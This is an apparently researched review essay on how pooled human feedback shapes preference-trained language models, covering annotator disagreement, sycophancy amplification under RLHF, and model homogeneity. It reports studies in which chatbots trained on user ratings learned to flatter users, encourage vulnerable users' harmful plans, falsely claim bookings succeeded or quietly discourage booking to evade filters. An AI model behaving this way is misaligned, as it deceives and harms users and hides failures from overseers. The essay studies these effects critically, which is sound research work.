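A finer reward scale can give worse results. *CoRPO* (2025) compared two scales in GRPO training. On tasks like those used in training, the average score was 0.56 with a four-point scale and 0.37 with a ten-point scale. The paper suggests that the small differences in partial credit on the longer scale gave the model a weaker signal. This doesn't contradict the result for DPO, because GRPO uses the size of each reward, while DPO uses only the order.

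### DPO, GRPO and two goals at once

In the last experiment, Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together.

| Training | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, toxicity only | −0.243 | +0.068 |
| DPO, emotional awareness only | About −0.146 | +0.083 |
| DPO, both | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| GRPO, both | −0.020 | +0.029 |

DPO had about eight times the effect of GRPO on toxicity and three times the effect on emotional awareness. Liu and colleagues also found that GRPO usually amplified a majority less than DPO did, so GRPO may change models less in this kind of set-up. But GRPO has to score answers that the model has just written, which no participant had rated. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers turned ratings of the original 1,761 responses into rewards for new ones. If that step worked badly, it may explain GRPO's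 smaller effect.

The first three rows show that adding the emotional-awareness data to the toxicity data cut the improvement in toxicity by about a third and didn't raise emotional awareness significantly above what toxicity training alone had achieved. Combining two sets of ratings that each improve a model can evidently produce a model that is worse on one measure, and hardly better on the other, than a model trained on one set alone.

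### The line between offensive and hateful

Majority voting is also standard in content moderation, where researchers have released datasets with every annotator's label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a set of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed about 950 posts in the test set. For 405 of these (42.6%), all three thought the post was harmful but disagreed about whether it was hate speech or merely offensive.

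Muhumuza and colleagues argue that people set different thresholds for hatred, and their best evidence is the words that annotators highlighted to justify their labels. In 58% of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels for these posts, at least half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but still disagreed. Careless reading can't easily explain these disagreements. But with three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, the researchers can't tell whether the differences are cultural or personal.

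The claim that disagreement is concentrated at this boundary is less certain. In the other 545 disputed posts, at least one annotator saw nothing wrong, which is arguably a more serious disagreement. Posts labelled offensive were the most disputed, at 68%, but "offensive" is the middle category, so annotators can confuse it with the category on either side.

The researchers then trained three classifiers based on BERT, a small language model from 2018. The first was trained on majority labels. The second was trained on the proportion of annotators who chose each label, so a 2–1 split became 67% and 33%. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged those outputs to make its prediction.

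| | Majority labels | Proportions | Separate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, undisputed posts | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Accuracy, hateful/offensive splits | 60% | 61% | 55% |
| Confidence when wrong on those splits | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Muhumuza and colleagues interpret the fall in accuracy as damage from majority voting that later training can't repair. But they measure accuracy against the majority label, so predicting the minority label counts as an error. Even one of the three original annotators, picked at random, would match the majority on only 67% of posts with a 2–1 split. Most of the fall would therefore be expected on disputed posts, whatever the training method. The classifier trained on proportions instead of majority votes lost just as much accuracy.

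The confidence figures are better evidence of harm. When the classifier trained on majority labels misclassified a post that annotators had split between hateful and offensive, it gave its answer an average probability of 71%, so a moderator would have had little warning that people disagreed about the post. Keeping the proportions reduced this average to 65%, and separate outputs reduced it to 50%. However, the classifier with separate outputs also recognised only a quarter of the disputed posts that the majority had called offensive.

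The numbers don't apply directly to a chat model. A classifier chooses among three labels, and its training doesn't push it towards high scores as RLHF does, so a chat model could exaggerate the majority's views much more. But a chat model can also explain why readers disagree about a post, which the classifier can't do.

Muhumuza and colleagues didn't test RLHF, and they describe extending their result to it as a hypothesis. It does seem likely that RLHF also loses information about how contested a judgment is. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which reviews research on disagreement among annotators, cites evidence that training on aggregated preferences rewards language models equally for decisive choices whether or not the annotators agreed. The result also matters more directly when developers use a classifier of this kind to filter a chat model's training data or its answers.

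### Questions with more than one acceptable answer

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that choosing one winning response discards others that people also accept. Their example is the year Malaysia became independent. A person could reasonably answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

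Twenty Malaysian participants judged language model responses to questions about local culture, language and politics. The questions were based on topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and three models each wrote one response to every question. Participants marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a reason, rather than choosing the best response. After filtering, 107 questions remained, with three participants for each.

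For 85 of the 107 questions (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of the three participants. Chua and colleagues call the majority-approved responses that don't win "hidden consensus". Picking one winner per question also exaggerated the differences between the models. The first model's responses won 57 questions, the second's 36 and the third's 14, but a majority approved 79, 80 and 73 of their responses, respectively. Some of the first model's lead may come from tie-breaking, since 41% of the questions had no single most accepted response.

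The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If each judgment had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of questions would have had two or more majority-approved responses. If all three participants must accept a response, 21.5% of questions have more than one accepted response, compared with about 18% by chance. The study therefore shows mainly that people find most of these responses acceptable when they don't have to choose between them. Chua and colleagues also acknowledge that they had too few participants to represent Malaysia.

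Discarding an acceptable response doesn't necessarily leave anyone worse off. In all four cases that the paper describes in detail, all three participants accepted the winning response, while only two accepted each discarded one, so a model that gave the winning response would have satisfied everyone. People can also accept two responses and still clearly prefer one.

A reward model scores each response, whereas the study assumes that it selects a single winner. A response that scores slightly below the top one disappears from the language model's output only if developers then train the model strongly to maximize the scores. Chua and colleagues trained no models, so their results describe the feedback before training.

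When annotators choose between two responses, their choice doesn't show whether they would have accepted the other one. Developers can find out by also asking them to mark each response as acceptable or not.

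## Sycophancy and manipulation learned from pooled feedback

Groups with opposite opinions can jointly teach a model to agree with the user, a rule that neither group holds. In a hypothetical example, two equally large groups of annotators disagree about rent control. Each annotator writes a message stating their own view, then chooses between a reply that supports rent control and one that opposes it. In both groups, 80% choose the reply that takes their side. None of them would want a chatbot that tells their opponents they are right, but 80% of the pooled choices favor the reply that agrees with the user.

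The reward model's input doesn't identify who gave a label, but it does include the message. After messages in favour of rent control, 80% of the labels favour the supporting reply, and after messages against it, 80% favour the opposing one. The reward model can fit both sets of labels by scoring the reply that agrees with the message higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. If the base policy gave both replies equal probability and the optimisation strength β were 10, the trained model would side with the writer almost every time. If the messages had given no hint of their authors' views, the labels would have cancelled out.

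Researchers use the word sycophancy for agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is wrong.

### When training makes a model agree more

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training increases agreement with false beliefs. They take a prompt whose author believes something false, and set A(y) to 1 if reply y endorses the belief and to 0 if it doesn't. The best policy under the RLHF objective multiplies each reply's base probability by exp(β · r(y)) / Z, so its agreement rate is E[A · exp(β · r)] / Z, averaged over the base policy's replies. Z is the average of exp(β · r), so subtracting the base policy's own agreement rate, E[A], leaves a covariance:

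change in agreement rate = Cov(A, exp(β · r)) / Z

The same identity holds for any other trait of a reply, such as its length. For a trait that is either present or absent, it takes a simpler form. If p is the base policy's agreement rate, m₁ the average of exp(β · r) among agreeing replies and m₀ the average among the others, then

change in agreement rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Agreement therefore rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the base policy almost never endorses the belief. This offers some protection on questions the model already answers confidently, but a large enough β can overcome it.

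When β is small, exp(β · r) is close to 1 + β · r, so the comparison reduces to whether agreeing replies score higher on average than the others. If they do, agreement rises. Shapira and colleagues call this the mean-gap condition.

### Which labels create the gap

The gap comes from mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If P is the share of annotators who choose the agreeing reply, the mixed-pair bias is

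B = E[ln(P / (1 − P))], averaged over mixed pairs

If the Bradley-Terry model fits the annotators' choices exactly, B equals the difference in average score between agreeing and correcting replies. For example, if 60% of annotators choose the agreeing reply in every mixed pair, B is ln(60/40), about 0.41. B can be positive both after messages that support a position and after messages that oppose it, so covering both sides of an issue doesn't remove the bias.

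B can be negative even when annotators prefer agreement in most mixed pairs. Suppose 90% of the agreeing replies are tactful and win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, while the other 10% are grovelling and win only 1%. Annotators then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but B is 0.9 · 0.41 − 0.1 · 4.60, or about −0.09. Very weak training would make the model agree slightly less.

Stronger training has the opposite effect in this example. Corrections score 0, tactful agreement scores 0.41 and grovelling scores −4.60. For a base policy that agrees half the time, a β of 1 raises the agreement rate to 57% and a β of 10 raises it to 98%, because training nearly eliminates the grovelling replies and favours the tactful ones. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the direction of change can reverse as β grows. The mean gap is therefore a convenient but unreliable indicator at the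 strengths developers usually use.

Pooled labels from people who disagree rarely fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing replies still get the higher average score if B exceeds ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the win rates of mixed pairs, and every actual and predicted win rate lies between δ and 1 − δ. If the average error is 2 percentage points and the win rates lie between 10% and 90%, the threshold is 0.22. A consistent 60/40 preference for agreement puts B above that.

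### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every reply that endorses a false belief, where

λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀))

In the example with tactful and grovelling replies, m₁ is about 52 and m₀ is 1 at a β of 10, so the penalty is about 0.4. This lowers the agreement rate from 98% to the base policy's 50%. They prove that, among policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF produces.

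The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that the base policy already had. It also requires a program that detects agreement and a way to know that the user's belief is false, so it doesn't help with rent control, where people dispute the right answer. A model trained against an imperfect detector might learn to endorse beliefs in ways that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from a reward model's scores and using the adjusted scores to pick the best of several answers.

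### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to answer accurately and correct the user. Three public reward models, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies.

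The reward models gave higher average scores to the corrective replies on most prompts, but to the agreeing replies on roughly 30% to 40%. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer.

The two sets of replies may also have differed in style. An instruction to support the user probably produces warmer, more confident text, and a reward model might score that text higher for its tone. The researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. Some of the questions also have no factual answer, such as one about the model's favourite colour that suggests blue.

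The next test used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Increasing N has a similar effect to increasing β. As the theory predicts, a larger N made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic where it had scored correction higher. This is partly to be expected, because the same reward model was used both to measure the preference and to pick the answers. But the result shows that a preference measured on replies written under instructions carries over to answers another model gives without those instructions.

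A version of Llama 3 8B trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the SFT version it started from. That comparison covers all the prompts together, and the reward models favoured correction on most of them, so the measured preferences alone don't explain the increase. These tests support the account of how training magnifies a bias towards agreement. They don't show that pooling opposed groups created the bias, because none of them varied the annotators' opinions.

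### Whether it matters who wrote the prompt

The rent control example depends on people judging replies to their own messages. If every message went to a randomly chosen annotator, half the annotators would share the author's view, the labels would split 50/50, and the reward model would learn no preference for agreement. Even a small overlap between authors and annotators brings the effect back. If authors label the replies to a fifth of the messages and random annotators label the rest, annotators choose the agreeing reply 56% of the time, and training at a β of 10 raises this to 92%.

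Shapira and colleagues conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic models when the person who writes the prompt also labels the answers. They haven't tested this. Annotators may also favour a supportive reply to someone whose belief they don't share, perhaps because it seems kinder. Having someone else label the answers wouldn't remove that bias.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, comparing three sets of human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on replies from competing models. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid workers take the role of the user. Community Alignment, which is meant to capture diverse values, collects choices from annotators in five countries. A language model graded how strongly each reply agreed with the user's claims and whether the agreement was appropriate. In the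 first three rows of the table, each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed more than the other, minus the percentage in which it agreed less. The last row gives the same difference for inappropriate agreement.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
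| Inappropriate agreement, all pairs | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

Chatbot Arena's large figure for invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, since its voters are real users with a stake in the conversation. HH-RLHF's small figure fits less well, because its workers also talked to the model themselves. The datasets also differ in topics, annotators and replies, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of authorship. A proper test would have authors and other people label the same pairs of replies.

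Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often reasonable, since users are often right. Annotators tended to reject replies that wrongly challenged a valid claim. But in HH-RLHF pairs where exactly one reply agreed inappropriately, annotators preferred that reply about 58% of the time. If agreement alone explained that split, training at a β of 10 would make a model that initially favored neither reply choose the agreeing one 96% of the time. The researchers didn't train models on these labels, so they can't say how much of the preference a trained model would learn.

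### Singling out vulnerable users

A prompt can reveal more about a user than their opinions, and in one simulation a chatbot learned to treat users differently according to how they were likely to rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. They used KTO, a method that learns from ratings of single conversations rather than comparisons between pairs. After each round of training, they collected new conversations with the updated model, continuing until user satisfaction stopped rising.

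The simulation had four environments, with about 128,000 opening situations between them.

| Environment | The user's situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit or plan | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | Wants a booking, but the booking tool fails | To claim success, or to steer the user away from booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
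| Political questions | Asks about a contested topic | To agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

The original model had gone through safety training and behaved well in almost all of these situations, apart from some cases of action advice. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful.

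In those runs, every simulated user's ratings could reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy environment more realistic by letting only a minority of users give such ratings. The background information described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when the vulnerable users made up 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still targeted these users when their descriptions no longer called them gullible. The researchers tested such small minorities only in the therapy environment.

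Strong training would normally almost erase a preference held by 2% of users, but here the prompt identified those users, so the other users' ratings didn't dilute theirs. In the rent control example, groups with opposing views train the model to agree with each user in the same way. The model can use whatever the prompt reveals about the user to give the reply that this kind of user would reward.

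Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful often worked better, but in the booking environment the chatbot stopped lying about its bookings and instead learned to discourage users from booking at all, which is harder to detect. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change because the tests seldom reproduce the situations in which the harm occurs.

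Williams and colleagues set up the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so it isn't surprising that training produced them. They describe the feedback in the action advice environment as unrealistic. The targeting is the more important finding, because it requires only a small group of users who reward bad advice and some clue to who they are. Paid annotators are usually less exposed to targeting, since the model generally has no information about which annotator will rate its answer.

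### Evidence from real users since 2024

Later work supports parts of this account. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, for signs that the chatbot might be disempowering people in ways they would regret. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for this. On artificial prompts, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply. Some real users evidently reward replies that may harm them, as the simulation assumed, though they may also want, on reflection, to let the chatbot decide.

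Information about the user can also make models more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, then a message in which that user made a doubtful claim. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, while a profile of a different person made little difference. This effect occurs when people use a model, and the experiment doesn't show whether feedback training caused it.

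*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback from a few ordinary users was enough to make a model spread false information to other users.

Developers also have reason to be careful with user ratings because the data can be noisy. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or react with a particular emoji, but found that the data remained noisy after extensive filtering. Trained annotators' preferences supplied the main reward. The team used only two of the predictors, for continuing and for thumbs-up, to help select training examples, and they say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open question.

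None of this work tests whether a model trained on real users' ratings learns to single out a rare group.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began to reverse it on April 28 because it had made the model too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

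The update combined several changes, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

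OpenAI's checks before release didn't prevent the problem. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because the users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said that no single default personality could suit the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

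The case shows that a widely used model can become markedly more sycophantic after an update, and that users' immediate approval is a poor safeguard against this. It doesn't prove that the ratings were the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no comparison with a version trained without the new signal. The case is also weak evidence about pooling in particular, because neither statement describes disagreement among users as a cause. If most users enjoy praise, the same thing could have happened among users who agreed about everything else.

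### Bias that raters share

The simplest alternative explanation is that nearly everyone prefers supportive replies. If so, a model trained on one group's labels would be as sycophantic as the pooled model, and diversity among annotators would not be the cause of the sycophancy.

An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows that sycophancy can arise without human disagreement. They had a language model write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the instructions rewarded agreement. The researchers then trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using another model's grades as the reward. Across 20 values, instructions that emphasised the value led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of replies on average, compared with 36.9% for instructions that emphasised its opposite. The rate was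 higher for every value, and the gap grew during training. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement, but 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that annotators who work under stress, or who read distressing material for long periods, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If working conditions give many annotators the same bias, collecting more labels won't average it out.

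In their model, if a share f of the labels comes from people under strain, and strain changes the probability of choosing the supportive reply by δ, the pooled preference moves by f · δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53/47. The resulting score gap is only 0.12, but training at a β of 10 would turn it into a 77% preference for the supportive reply.

A large number of annotators can also give false confidence. Suppose 1,000 people work in groups of 200 under shared conditions, and judgments within each group have a correlation of 0.1. Their labels provide only about as much information as labels from 48 independent people. The correlation makes the average bias harder to measure precisely, but doesn't change its size.

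All of these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. The public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot replies. The researchers predict that annotators' preference for unconditional support will rise with the time they have spent on distressing content, and that the effect on models will be strongest for prompts about trauma or loneliness. Outsiders can look for this pattern across prompts in released models, but checking whether annotators' preferences change with exposure requires records of what each person read and when, which the companies don't publish.

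## Surveys of people compared with audits of released models

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked 15,000 people which answers they preferred and compared their choices with what 21 released models wrote. Most of the team worked at Meta.

### What people chose and what models wrote

The study measured two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion, family ties, authority and national pride, to secular-rational values, which prioritise reason and individual autonomy. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security and are associated with low trust in outsiders, to self-expression values, which emphasise diversity, environmental protection and a say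 in decisions.

The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The 60 prompts were everyday requests, such as help talking to one's mother or a headline for a blog post about a holiday in Miami. Each participant saw 20 prompts, each with four short responses written by Llama 3.3 70B. One response was the model's default answer, and the researchers picked the other three to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position. The two Inglehart-Welzel dimensions accounted for 70% of the prompts.

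Each choice scored 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expression, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or survival. The researchers averaged each person's scores on each dimension. Most people were near the middle, but every country had a substantial share of people in each of the four quadrants. The countries differed little, perhaps because the prompts weren't political.

The models answered the same prompts in their own words, 20 times each, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer fell on one side or the other of the balanced response. Its judgments matched the researchers' labels on 80% to 91% of the survey responses. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the quadrant for secular-rational and self-expression values. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way but less strongly, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival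 values.

Zhang and colleagues then took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

The other 59% would not necessarily dislike the models' answers. Participants in the United States picked Llama's default response 61% of the time, and even in India, where it was least popular, they picked it 35% of the time. The main analysis leaves these choices out because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave that side two of the four options. With the default included, people's scores shift towards self-expression but stay balanced between traditional and secular-rational values. Many participants may have picked the default because they thought it was the best-written answer.

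Leaving out those choices also makes each person's score very noisy. A typical US participant would have only five or six choices left across the two dimensions, or about three on each. If everyone had picked at random among the three remaining responses, the scores would still have centred on the middle and reached all four quadrants, and about 40% of people would have scored at or above the midpoint on both dimensions. The reported 41% is therefore about what chance would produce if the lowest model scores were near the midpoint.

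So the survey is weak evidence that individuals hold stable, opposed preferences about everyday answers. A smaller preparatory study gives the idea some support. About 200 people in each country evaluated responses and wrote their own, and these two dimensions stood out as ones on which people wanted different things. The evidence for the models' lean is stronger, since it doesn't depend on how consistent the participants were.

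### Answers that annotators never see

The models' lean matters for training because models usually write the responses that annotators compare. In reply to "I'm struggling with a loss", for example, some people would want a response that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidates are secular, an annotator who wants a religious response can't express that preference by choosing among them.

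Borda scores depend on which responses developers sample, and in the extreme case one kind of response is missing altogether. Across the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, only 15% of sets of four candidate responses included at least one traditional answer, and 30% included at least one survival answer. An annotator who always preferred traditional answers could therefore act on that preference for only about one prompt in seven. Recruiting a more diverse group of annotators wouldn't help. Their labels might even agree, because the candidates didn't differ in the ways that would reveal their different preferences.

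Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random, didn't reliably widen the range of values. The researchers instead used what they call negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer to 53%, although the instruction named neither.

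The next experiment tested what models could learn from each kind of candidate set. It compared three sources of responses to the opening prompts from PRISM: independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B, the original PRISM responses from 21 models, and deliberately varied responses from Llama 3.3 70B alone. GPT-4o labelled every set in the role of an annotator who always wanted one particular value. After training, GPT-4o judged how often the new model expressed that value more than the original model did, so 50% means no change. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B after SFT and DPO.

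| Value the labels favoured | Independent samples, one model | Independent samples, 21 models | Deliberately varied samples, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Varied candidates gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model size. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller model towards survival values by showing it ten examples. Taking candidates from 21 models helped much less than asking one model for varied candidates, because the 21 models tended to favour the same values.

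This experiment didn't combine labels from different judges, because every label in a set came from one judge with one aim. Training on candidate responses sampled independently from one model still failed to teach traditional values. So when a model trained on pooled labels fails to reflect a minority's preferences, the cause may be the candidate responses, and changing how developers combine the labels wouldn't fix that.

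The size of the improvement is less certain. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, and the instruction asked for the varied values that the test measured. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the same benefit for other kinds of preference. In the GRPO runs, they often used a stronger KL penalty with the independent samples to stop the models from collapsing into refusals, which would have limited how much training could change those models. The DPO runs in the table all used the same penalty.

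### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta used this sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied responses and one default response. Meta told them to follow their own opinions, whereas many companies give annotators a set of criteria.

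Some features of the dataset make it useful for studying disagreement. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion on a prompt divides. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and the data show which comparisons came from the same person. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of cases.

The annotators aren't representative of their countries' populations. They had to know some English, most had more education than the general population, and 69% of those in India were men. Many people over 55 needed help with the software by video call. The release includes a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches each country's mix of age, gender and ethnicity, but not its mix of education or politics.

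### How alike the models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for convergence in a more general sense. They collected about 26,000 real requests that have many good answers, and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. To compare the answers, they converted each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measured the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

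In 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began a description of iPhone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. In a two-dimensional plot, metaphors about time from 25 models formed two main clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

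Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 judgments of each of 500 pairs. They compared these with scores from six leading reward models and from language models used as judges. The scores matched people's average ratings less closely among responses of similar quality or responses that people disagreed about.

Part of this drop is a statistical effect of comparing responses whose average ratings vary less. Suppose a reward model's score is the average human rating plus a random error, and the two have the same standard deviation. The correlation between score and rating is then 0.71. If the ratings' standard deviation is halved and the errors stay the same, the correlation falls to 0.45. Choosing responses of similar quality narrows the range of ratings, and choosing contested ones probably does too, because a response that divides people tends to have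 an average near the middle of the scale. The drop therefore doesn't show that reward models make larger errors on contested responses, though even ordinary errors can matter once strong training magnifies them.

### What survives the re-analysis

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged the study's main claims in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, partly using response data that the original team had shared.

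Their most important objection is to the original baseline, which was answers to unrelated requests, with a median similarity of about 0.11. Answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they would be far more similar than that even if people had written them. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how they sorted the ideas, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8.

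In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas, so the effect is real but much smaller than the first baseline suggested. The ratio is rough because the original figure is for answers from the same model, while the new baseline draws on a pool of 43 models.

Nobody has measured how similar people's own answers would be. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, and human writers might choose it very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot study with human writers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

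The evidence doesn't support the two clusters. The plot reduces each embedding to two dimensions, which kept only 25% to 41% of the variation in the new data. When a language model labelled the metaphors in 2,150 of the original responses, 90% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. In new responses from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics the team tried. This correction hardly makes the models look more varied, since one metaphor dominates instead of two.

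The last dispute is about remedies. The version of *Artificial Hivemind* that Schaeffer and colleagues quote concludes that the problem needs solutions in training, while another version presents training and sampling methods as complementary. The re-analysis tested five rewordings of the metaphor request, including one that told the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. All five made the embeddings more varied. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a language model could classify. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, many more responses became impossible to classify, and the researchers didn't test quality.

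Several findings still hold. The high similarity among a single model's answers also appeared in newer models, where it averaged 0.805. Models often settle on one dominant answer, and their answers to the same request are too alike to contain different ideas. The rewording results are also consistent with Meta's experiment with varied candidates, because in both, changing the instructions produced answers that the models rarely gave by default. The evidence doesn't show that models are more uniform than people.

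### What reward models favour

Auditors can test reward models more directly by having them score every option in a survey question. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) scored the options with seven open reward models and converted each score r into a percentage share, exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all the options. Elle then compared these shares with the answers of 60 demographic groups on 493 questions from OpinionQA, and did something similar with PRISM. An alignment of 1 means the two distributions match exactly.

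Overall alignment depended mostly on the reward model and ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 on PRISM. The ranking of groups by alignment was more stable across reward models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. The reward models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with strong political views ranked low. Instructing the reward models to represent a particular group made almost no difference.

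This ranking seems to conflict with the secular, self-expressive lean that Meta found, but the method may explain much of it. A reward model that gave every option nearly the same score would split its answers evenly and look closest to whichever groups were most divided. People with strong political views would look furthest away because they tend to agree with one another. The ranking may therefore depend more on how evenly a group's answers are spread than on which opinions the reward models favour.

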